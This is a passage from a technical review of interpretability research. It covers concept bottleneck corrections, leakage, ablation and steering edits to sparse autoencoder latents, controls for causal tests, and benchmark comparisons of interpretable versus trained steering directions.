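A model might output 0.9 for "striped" on zebras and 0.6 on tigers. Both values count as "striped", but the final layer can learn to predict "zebra" when the value is above 0.75. If a person then confirms that a tiger is striped, the value rises from 0.6 to 1 and the model's answer changes to "zebra". The correction is true and agrees with the model's own concept prediction, but it causes an error because it erases the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 that the final layer used to tell the animals apart.

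To test this, the researchers gave each model its own predictions, rounded to "present" or "absent", instead of the true values. This adds no new knowledge, so any change in accuracy must come from overwriting the original numbers. They used the same robots and concepts as for the true corrections. The table gives the changes in accuracy on those robots, in percentage points, averaged over correcting up to one, up to three and all concepts.

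| Concepts | Model's own rounded answers | True values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True list | 0.0 | +25.4 | +25.4 |
| Six foot shapes | 0.0 | +27.7 | +27.7 |
| Six foot shapes, annotated by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.4 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | 0.0 |
| Single words chosen with CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 | 0.0 |

The last column shows what the true values contributed beyond the effect of overwriting. They accounted for the whole gain in the first two rows and contributed nothing in the last two. With CLIP's annotations, they made the results slightly worse, perhaps because CLIP had annotated the robots wrongly and the model had learned meanings that didn't match the concepts' names.

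The last three rows also use a different design, the label-free bottleneck model, so they differ from the other rows in more than annotations. In that design, a correction sets a concept's score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. Such extreme scores may do some damage even without leakage.

Corrections can help despite leakage. In the concept embedding model with the true list, overwriting the vectors lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, but using the true values still raised it by 18.0 points overall. With CLIP's annotations, the same design seemed almost unharmed by corrections. Its accuracy stayed at 84.8% after every correction, mainly because the researchers' rule selected only about 5% of robots to correct.

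### Removing the leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

This also leaves no obvious value to set the unit to when correcting it. A unit usually outputs a number *z*, which the model converts into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite *z*, so researchers use the 95th percentile of *z*. But *z* can vary widely among images with the concept, and if those differences carry other information, no single value is right for all the images.

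Almudévar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that penalises the difference between a unit's value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The closer the units get to their targets, the less other information they can carry. A correction replaces the unit's value with the target.

Removing leakage makes a complete list of concepts more important. In the task with pairs of digits, the two concepts limit a model without leakage to 27% accuracy. The penalty also requires annotations for every concept, so it can't by itself make up for poor annotations.

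A low leakage score isn't always a good sign. Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much more information about the answer each predicted concept value contains than its true value does. One design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer directly from the image until someone corrects a concept.

### Corrections on real images

The same pattern appeared when Skirzyński and colleagues compared human annotations with CLIP's on photographs of skin lesions and birds.

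| Images and annotations | Before correction | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species, people | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species, CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird results come from a single training run. The human annotations for birds are also noisy, since the researchers didn't clean them up by majority vote as Koh and colleagues had. Even so, the 40-point loss with CLIP's annotations is too large to dismiss. The two skin models were almost equally accurate at first, so no one could have told from accuracy alone which one a doctor could usefully correct.

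The label-free model with no corrections is the most accurate bird model in the table, so someone who only wants the species would choose it. But its concept values are a poor basis for a person to check and revise its answers.

### Who supplies the true value

In practice, the people or models that correct concepts make mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. With the true list, letting this expert correct at most one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%. Correcting all of them raised it only to 86.0%, because more of the corrections replaced right predictions with wrong ones.

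A language model given larger versions of the images was also right about 80% of the time, but its corrections were far less useful. Averaged over the true and incomplete lists, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model only 11%. The language model recognised knees no better than chance, and knees were what the bottleneck model most needed help with. When the researchers swapped only the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the results swapped too. An overall accuracy of 80% is therefore a poor guide to how useful a source's corrections will be.

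Corrections can also fail because the final layer gives the concept no weight. The researchers trained a version in which knees could not count as evidence against a type, although they do under the true rule. The final layer gave knees a weight of zero. Before correction, this version was more accurate than the original model because it no longer relied on a bad knee detector. But correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original.

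### Editing weights instead of values

If nobody knows the true value of a discovered concept, one option is to change how the model uses it. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* presents UCBM, a model that finds its concepts with nonnegative matrix factorisation. UCBM measures how closely an image's activation aligns with each concept, sets weak matches to zero, and multiplies the rest by weights for each class. On ImageNet, it used an average of 21 of its 3,000 concepts per image and classified 79.0% of images correctly, compared with 80.9% for the original network.

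For ten ImageNet classes, the researchers named the concepts by hand. They then gave GPT-4o a misclassified image and the most influential concepts with their names and weights, and asked for a change that would fix this answer without affecting others. In one case, the bottleneck model mistook an electric ray for a stingray, with a score of 1.65 for "electric ray" and 1.97 for "stingray". The concept "blue dotted ray skin" had a value of 2.45 and a weight of 0.36 for "electric ray". Raising that weight to 0.50 would add 0.34 to the "electric ray" score and correct the answer.

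Changing a concept's weight also affects every other image with that concept. GPT-4o's edits were often so large that the model began to misclassify images it had got right. The researchers scaled the edits down and used the test images to pick the best size, which they acknowledge gives only an upper bound on how well this works. When they picked the size using the training images instead, they still fixed each error but sometimes introduced new ones.

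A successful edit doesn't show that the concept's name is right. In the same example, one influential concept had a value of 1.19 but was named only with a question mark. Raising its weight for "electric ray" by 0.3 would have changed the answer just as well. The names may have helped GPT-4o choose a sensible edit, but testing that would require giving it the same information with the names removed or shuffled.

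### Swapping values at random

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, use a test that needs no true values. Their model, LCBM, learns its own concepts from images and class names. Each concept is either on or off and has a vector that determines how much it counts towards each class. They switch a concept off by setting its value to 0, and on by setting its value to 1 and replacing its vector with a typical one learned during training.

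The researchers point out that correcting a concept is difficult when nobody has defined it. They instead flipped concepts between on and off at random and checked that accuracy fell as they flipped more of them. It did, and on most datasets LCBM lost at least as much accuracy as competing models. When the task was to tell even digits from odd ones, accuracy fell only to 50%, but that is no better than guessing between two classes.

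A fall in accuracy shows that the model uses its concepts, whereas some models could display concepts that have no influence on their answers. But the fall is not evidence about what the concepts mean. The test doesn't use their names, so the result would be the same if someone shuffled the names or if nobody could understand any of the concepts. A model with severe leakage would also pass, because random swaps destroy leaked information too.

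De Santis and colleagues could have run the stricter test on the five of their seven datasets that have concept annotations. They matched LCBM's concepts to these annotations one-to-one, with average F1 scores ranging from 0.55 on birds to 0.88 on even and odd digits. Replacing the matched concepts' values with the true ones would have shown whether accuracy also rises when the changes are right.

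## Whether changing a discovered concept changes the output

A bottleneck model computes its answer from its concept values, so correcting one of those values can directly change the answer. In an ordinary network, the later layers receive the whole activation and may use any part of it, so they may not use a discovered direction. Researchers test whether the direction affects the output by changing the activation along it while the network runs.

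### Five kinds of edit

Suppose a latent has direction *d*, of length 1, and value *z* on some input. Most edits replace *z* with another value *c* and leave the rest of the activation *h* alone:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *z*)*d*.

Zero-ablation sets *c* to 0, and mean-ablation sets it to the latent's average over some set of inputs. Clamping holds the latent at a value the researcher picks. Patching copies the value from a run on another input, for example from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. Steering by a fixed amount differs slightly because it adds the same multiple of *d* regardless of *z*.

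Here is what each edit adds to the activation if the latent's average is 0.5:

| Edit | Latent at 3 | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | −3*d* | nothing |
| Mean-ablation | −2.5*d* | 0.5*d* |
| Clamping at 10 | 7*d* | 10*d* |
| Patching from an input where it is 2 | −1*d* | 2*d* |
| Steering by 4 | 4*d* | 4*d* |

Zero-ablation shows what a latent contributes to the output where it is active, while clamping and steering show how its direction can affect the output, even on inputs where the model would not normally use it. Mean-ablating a rare latent also adds a little of the concept to nearly every token.

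### What the edit leaves in place

The formula keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error *e*, where *h* = *ĥ* + *e* and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Changing the latent from *z* to *c* turns *ĥ* into *ĥ* + (*c* − *z*)*d*, and adding *e* back gives *h*′.

Some studies leave out the reconstruction error. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) ran models on the edited reconstruction alone, so part of any change in the output may come from the imperfect reconstruction. One experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. Both runs omit the same error, though neither exactly matches the original model. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method for image models that isolates the change by subtracting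 the unedited reconstruction from the edited one.

Keeping the error also has a drawback, because the error may contain part of the concept. Suppose the later layers detect snow from an activation's component along one direction, and that component is 5 units long. The snow latent contributes 3 units, an overlapping latent 1, and the error 1. Zeroing the snow latent leaves 2 units. If the model answers "wolf" whenever the component exceeds 1.5 units, its answer stays the same. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that information about a concept can remain recoverable after the latents selected for it are ablated. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

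### Controls for a fair test

A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will change its output, so researchers need to test random directions of the same size for comparison. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a language model's personas, tested 50 random directions in each of three layers, scaled to the peak activations of real latents. Between 15% and 31% of the random directions had a distinct, consistent effect, compared with 74% to 79% of the selected latents. A consistent effect alone therefore would not have distinguished a latent from a random direction.

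The comparison with random directions also depends on the steering strength. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), random directions scored 13.4% on the study's measure of steering at the strength chosen in advance, and all 15 dictionaries scored higher. At higher strengths, the random directions reached 48%. Scores for dictionaries that differed only in their random seed were up to 18.4 points apart, so a single training run could easily give a misleading result.

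The size of a fixed-strength edit relative to the activation it changes can vary from token to token. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments on Qwen, activations had an average length of 1,577 in the prompt but only about 840 in the reply. An edit of length 1,000 is about 63% of the average length in the prompt and 119% of the average in the reply.

Random directions can be too easy a control, since later layers may be insensitive to many of them. Hoang and colleagues instead compared their chosen latents with other latents that were active about as often and as strongly. In one task, the prompt contains examples of which word pairs go with which answer, such as "produce" and "smell" with "find". Removing nine chosen latents from a TopK autoencoder reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable ones reduced it to 93.6% on average over 20 random draws. The gap was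 much smaller on a copying task with a ReLU autoencoder, where accuracy was 95.7% without the chosen latents and 98.3% without comparable ones.

A researcher who tries thousands of latents and keeps the one with the largest effect has partly selected for luck, so the final test should use prompts that played no part in the choice. The researcher should also predict whether the effect will be positive or negative. If the concept is named "snow", removing it should make "wolf" less likely, and adding it should make "wolf" more likely. If the direction were meaningless, one such prediction would be right half the time, and ten independent predictions would all be right about once in 1,024 tries.

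Finally, the test should measure side effects. One way is to divide the change in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs. If removing the concept "snow" lowers the score for "wolf" by 2 and changes other scores by 0.1 on average, the ratio is 20. A ratio near 1 suggests that the edit caused general damage. For generated text, Bhalla and colleagues measure how often an edit introduces the intended topic and how much coherence the text loses.

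### Why discovery scores can't settle the question

Researchers often choose latents whose activations are associated with a behaviour, as measured by a correlation, a difference between group averages, or a probe. These measures are observational because they depend only on what the unmodified model does, whereas ablation and steering are interventions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, work out when observational evidence can predict the effects of interventions.

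Let *H* be the activation on a random prompt, *F*(*H*) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(*H*) the change an edit makes to the activation. Guo and colleagues define the edit's attribution as

α(Δ) = E[Δ(*H*)ᵀ∇*F*(*H*)].

The gradient ∇*F*(*H*) gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation. The attribution α is the dot product of this gradient with the edit, averaged over prompts. If the edit is (2, 0) and the gradients on two prompts are (0.3, 5) and (0.1, −4), the dot products are 0.6 and 0.2, so α is 0.4. Kim and colleagues' score for concept activation vectors uses the same kind of derivative but measures only how often it is positive.

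Observed activations generally don't determine α. Suppose two prompts have activations (*x*₁, *x*₂) = (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The functions *F* = *x*₁, *F* = *x*₁ + 100*x*₂ and *F* = *x*₁ − 100*x*₂ all fit these observations, but adding 1 to *x*₂ would change the output by 0, 100 and −100 respectively. Any correlation or probe based on these prompts is the same in all three cases, so it can't determine even the sign of the effect. More prompts help only if their activations vary in *x*₂.

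This problem was extreme in Guo and colleagues' data. They analysed prompts in groups of at most 11 with the same answer and length, and more than 99.9% of the magnitude of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which a group's activations varied. A larger sample would cover more directions. The result is an argument against relying on observational scores, but not against studying the model, because anyone with access to the model can compute the gradient.

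### Three ways a probe's prediction can go wrong

A probe can still predict how much an edit changes the output. Its slope measures how much the output rises, across ordinary prompts, for each unit of the concept, and multiplying the slope by the average edit gives the predicted change, ρ. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference ρ − α equals the sum of two terms minus a third.

The omitted-variable term is the easiest to see. Suppose an activation has two entries that are always equal, *H* = (*X*, *X*), and the output is the second one, *F* = *x*₂. Whenever the first entry is higher by 1, so is the output, so a probe on the first entry predicts that adding 1 to it will raise the output by 1. But this edit changes the activation to (*X* + 1, *X*) and leaves the output at *X*, even though the probe is an excellent detector of whatever *X* stands for. In a language model, the two entries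 might be copies of the same information at two tokens, or two latents that share a concept.

The Stein residual arises when the output is nonlinear, because a probe fits one slope across all prompts, and the slope at each prompt may differ from it. The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the edit is correlated with the model's sensitivity. This can happen in ablation, where the edit is larger on prompts that activate the latent more. The covariance is zero for fixed-size steering.

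Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column below adds the change one would actually measure.

| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | Attribution | Actual average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | *x*³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | (*X*, *X*) | *x*₂ | add 1 to first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | *x*²/4 | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

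Attribution can also be wrong, because it extrapolates from the slope at the starting point. In the first example, it gives 3 when the true change is 4. In the last example, it is off by a factor of two, while the probe happens to be exactly right.

### How large the gap is in language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An observational method for scoring importance selected 39 latents for this task. Removing the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large (24 against 97). The gradient predicted both changes closely.

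They chose this example afterwards, by a rule that required the attribution-based choice to do better, so it is only an illustration. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, removing the lower-ranked latent raised the probability by only about 0.01.

When Guo and colleagues systematically removed single latents, the gradient on each prompt predicted the sign of the change in output 91 to 97% of the time, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below the 50% expected by chance because it reads only the last token. It predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16 to 54% of cases.

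Probes also overstated the size of effects. For the 380 latents with the steepest probe slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering edit. Attribution was closer to the measured effect for every one of these latents.

The approximation fails for large edits. When the researchers moved an activation by as much as a latent's highest observed value, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4 to 24% of the latents chosen by the importance method. At five times that distance, the share rose to 65 to 74%, so steering at that strength requires measuring the effect directly.

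Removing many latents together can cause the same problem. On the prompt about Italy, the gradients predicted that removing either of two sets of ten latents would make "Italian" more likely, but removing either set made it less likely. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures such interactions in steering. Adding up the effects of single latents left an estimated residual of 0.64, and allowing for interactions between pairs reduced it to 0.39. In a comparison of six autoencoders, reconstruction error was a poor predictor of how well the effects combined.

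Attribution is still useful for choosing what to edit. Sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance method in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage over that method could be due to chance. These comparisons measure the size of the effects, and large effects aren't necessarily the ones someone wants.

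### A perfect match that never responds

A latent can point in exactly the same direction as a concept and still be useless for ablation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this in toy models, where the true directions are known. A small network compressed 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained two TopK autoencoders on the network's activations, a good one and a deliberately poor one, and counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction.

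The good autoencoder recovered all 22 concepts, but for 2 of them the matching latent was never active when the concept was present. The poor one recovered 18, and 3 of those had the same problem. Bal calls such latents causally inert. The abstract's much higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the poor autoencoder's 22 best matches were inert. Only one of those 17 met the 0.90 threshold.

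All the inert matches in the later run have the same cause. The network had stored some concepts in pairs, with the two concepts in opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one latent for each pair. Since a latent's value can't be negative, it responded to one concept and stayed at zero for the other. It therefore couldn't detect the second concept, and ablating it had no effect on that concept. But its direction still worked for steering. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, the second concept rose strongly and almost nothing else changed.

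Much of this problem would disappear if the matching took sign into account. Checking how often a latent is active on examples of its concept would also catch it, with almost no extra work. A small test on GPT-2 used 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### The same edit in different contexts

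Removing a latent may affect the output in every context but change different words each time. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They then tested whether these changes had a consistent direction across contexts.

Very few latents had effects in a single consistent direction. Only 3 of the 239 latents that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt did. Among latents selected for their role in recalling a city's country, the counts were 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in three kinds of autoencoder. More of these factual latents (14%, 36% and 30%) had effects confined to a few directions. Many latents in both groups fitted none of the researchers' categories, so the results don't fully describe how effects vary.

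Removing a latent can have a predictable effect even if it changes the output in a different direction on each prompt. Suppose removing a copying latent lowers the score of "apple" by 2 when the model should copy "apple", and lowers the score of "car" by 2 when it should copy "car". These changes affect different tokens, but in both cases the word to be copied becomes less likely. A test of a latent named "copying" should therefore predict the affected word separately for each prompt, because steering the model towards one fixed set of words would miss what the latent does.

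### Edits that push activations outside their normal range

An edit can also create an activation that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof for patching. Suppose all normal activations lie within 5 units of the origin, including (5, 0) and (0, 5). Patching the second entry of (0, 5) into (5, 0) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 units from the origin and so outside the normal range, even though each entry is normal on its own. They found that several common methods, including ordinary autoencoder reconstructions, also shift activations away from normal ones.

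The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. But if it activates a part of the network that plays no role on ordinary inputs, the edit may produce the expected answer through a computation the model doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models to see whether anyone would notice them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but some edits activated them. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

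Measuring how far an edited activation lay from normal ones did not identify the edits that worked through hidden pathways. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures had ROC-AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, and these edits were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the others. A better test restricts every later neuron to its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer and measures how much of the edit's effect remains. This test had ROC-AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

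In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where Liu and Chen searched for a direction that worked while excluding those known to carry the real signal. They tested patches and directions found by such searches, not autoencoder latents, so these rates may not apply to latents. Still, the difference suggests that edits optimised to succeed deserve more suspicion.

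Zeroing a latent is often a milder edit, since most latents are at zero on most inputs. It can still produce an odd combination of concepts, such as "apple" without "fruit". *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curved surface on which natural activations lie. If activations for the months formed a circle, a straight line from January to July would pass through the empty middle, while this method would go around the edge.

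### What an effect doesn't prove

An effect in one experiment doesn't establish that a concept is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, and Guo and colleagues say that attribution shows neither. Suppose two latents are each either 0 or 1, and the output is the larger of the two. Turning on either latent is sufficient to make the output 1, but neither is necessary, because turning one off when both are on changes nothing. If the output is the smaller of the two, each latent is necessary but not sufficient. Turning one off when both are on changes the output from 1 to 0, while turning one on when both are off has no effect.

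Ablation alone would not reveal the latents' importance in the first case, nor would steering alone in the second. With two latents, a researcher can distinguish the cases by applying both interventions to the latents individually and together. With thousands of latents, nobody can test every combination. Later layers also sometimes compensate for what an ablation removes.

An effect on the output supports a concept's name only if the name predicted that effect. If removing a direction changes "wolf" to "husky" for animals in snow, the direction's name could be "snow", "pale background" or "winter". To choose between these names, researchers need images for which the names predict different effects, such as a wolf in front of a white wall or in a winter forest without snow.

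## Whether interpretable concepts are better for steering

Sparse autoencoders are appealing partly because someone could pick a latent named "baseball" from a list and turn it up to make a model write about baseball. This assumes that if people can interpret a latent, they can also steer with it. Since 2025, researchers have tested that assumption on a shared benchmark, with mixed results.

### What AxBench measures

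Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of steering. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and has to follow it while working in a given concept, such as baseball. A language model then rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

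score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any rating is 0.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of three scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give two examples. They turned up a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. When they turned up a latent for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. The judge gave that response 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 0. The arithmetic means would have been 1.67 and 1.

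Here are the average scores for Gemma-2-9B, on concepts taken from latents in two of its layers:

| Method | What it starts from | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the concept's name | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | example texts | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | example texts | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | annotated examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
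| Difference-in-means | annotated examples | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latent chosen by its name | the concept's name | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latent chosen by ROC-AUC | annotated examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Difference-in-means steers with the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. It takes almost no computation but still beat the autoencoder in layer 20.

A response that avoids a zero on all three criteria gets an overall score of at least 1, so an average of 0.191 means that at most 19% of the responses met all three even minimally. With prompting, at least 54% did.

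The last row is the most relevant to the assumption. For each concept, the researchers looked for the latent that best detected it in annotated examples. These latents steered no better than the ones chosen by name.

Prompting has an advantage here because developers train these models to follow instructions. The benchmark also scores each latent against its machine-written name. If the name is wrong, prompting still produces the concept the judge is looking for, while a latent that steers well towards a different concept gets a zero.

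### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame much of the poor result on the choice of latents. Some latents mainly detect a pattern in the input, and others mainly push the model towards certain words. To tell them apart, the researchers list the 20 tokens that each latent's direction promotes most.

The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they turn the latent up sharply while the model reads "In my experience,". They then calculate how much this raises

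*P* = (1 − *r*/*V*)*p*,

where *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, *r* is its rank among all possible next tokens and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. If the token ends up near the top, *r*/*V* is close to 0, so the output score is roughly the increase in its probability. It takes about six seconds per latent and needs no annotations.

One latent in an early layer responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Turning it up moderately did nothing useful. Turning it up much further made the model continue "She saw a" with "school" over and over, as if the last word had been "primary". A latent in a later layer promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

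In a random sample of 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma models, high input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Few latents had both, and those that did often made the model write a word that goes with the expected one. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

A readable latent may steer badly. For example, a latent that activates on one word in the input is easy to name, and its activations are easy to predict, but the model may use it only to work out what comes after that word.

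Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test, keeping only latents above a given output score:

| Latents | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Result reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, in the new test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure comes from comparing the last row with the first. In their own test, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31, compared with using all latents.

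Part of the difference between the first two rows probably comes from the scoring. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response first. Suppose one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each has a harmonic mean of 0, so AxBench's average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score. The new test also used a different judge.

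Filtering also removes concepts from the test, while the scores for fine-tuning and difference-in-means cover all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that its latent was filtered out. The output score helps to find latents that steer, but the evidence that autoencoders have caught up with methods trained on examples is weaker than it looks from the table.

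### Better names, at the cost of annotations

Jørgensen and Hansen got results closer to those of fine-tuning when they steered with the latents they had named after Stack Exchange tags. For each latent, they tried 20 steering strengths, chose the best one using some of the responses and scored it on the rest.

With tags from several of the forums, Gemma-2-9B's average score was about the same as the LoRA score Wu and colleagues reported, but prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA is loose because that score comes from a different list of concepts. The tags also made the task easier, since prompting improved too when the concept was something simple like "baseball".

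Easier names don't explain the whole improvement. On the concept rating alone, the autoencoder came close to prompting, which it had not done with machine-written names. The selected latents also steered better than randomly chosen ones, even when the researchers judged them by their old machine-written names.

The method requires a minimum output score, but dropping that requirement made only a modest difference. This result is more encouraging for interpretability than AxBench's last row, because latents selected as good detectors steered well here. The way the method defines detection may explain why. It counts a latent as present in a post only if the latent is active on more than 5% of the tokens, and the threshold is often higher. This favours latents for whole topics over latents for single words such as "primary", and a topic may be easier to bring into an answer than a single word.

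However, the tags used for naming are annotations. The method therefore loses much of its advantage over LoRA and difference-in-means, which also learn from examples of the concept. It also may not transfer easily, since the researchers couldn't get good steering from a set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Ninety autoencoders

These studies used a few existing autoencoders. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They calculated two scores for each autoencoder, both averaged over 100 latents. The first, an automated interpretability score, is based on how well a language model can predict the latents' activity from their names. The second is an AxBench steering score.

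They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of autoencoders, one checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

The result was 0.298, which means the rankings agreed on about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval was 0.16 to 0.42, so the connection is probably real but weak.

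Some correlation between interpretability and steering scores is almost guaranteed, because both depend on the same latent names. If a latent's name is wrong, the judge can't use it to predict the latent's activity and is unlikely to find the named concept in the steered text. Sparsity may also contribute to the correlation. When autoencoders were grouped by their number of active latents, the correlation within groups averaged only 0.165, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation was highest in the sparsest group (0.54) and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups.

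The results for individual latents are stronger evidence against the assumption that more interpretable latents are better for steering. When Wang and colleagues steered with only the 10% of latents that had the best interpretability scores, the average steering score was 35% lower on Gemma-2-2B and 19% lower on Gemma-2-9B than when latents were not selected for interpretability, but 10% higher on Qwen-2.5-3B.

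The kinds of names in the test may be partly responsible. They include "mathematical notation" and the word "from" in contexts that imply distance. It is easy to predict when a latent with such a name is active, but hard to say what it would mean to steer an answer towards it.

### Selecting latents by their effect on confidence

Wang and colleagues also proposed a new way to choose latents. They turn one latent up while the model reads "From my experience," and record how the probability of the most likely next token changes. If that probability is *p* before and *p*′ after, the change in token confidence is

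Δ*C* = log *p* − log *p*′.

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, Δ*C* is −1.39. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, Δ*C* is +1.39. Both are large effects, so latents at either extreme are candidates. It doesn't matter which token is most likely or whether that token is related to the latent's name.

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
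| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that selection by token confidence improves the steering score by 52.52% over selection by output score. This figure is the difference in percentage points between the two methods' average gains over no selection, which were 127.63% for token confidence and 75.11% for output score. Compared directly, token confidence gave steering scores 41%, 37% and 13% higher than output score did on the three models.

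Even these gains may be overestimated. For each autoencoder, the researchers formed several sets of latents, tested how well each set steered and kept the best, which selects for luck as well as quality. The advantage also didn't hold in every case, as one design on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.389 when latents were selected by output score and 0.143 when they were selected by token confidence.

Autoencoders often split a concept among several latents, so choosing a single best latent may be the wrong approach. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, picking the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behaviour steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, so adding these similar latents could recover parts of the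 concept that the ranking missed.

### How selection can make the correlation disappear

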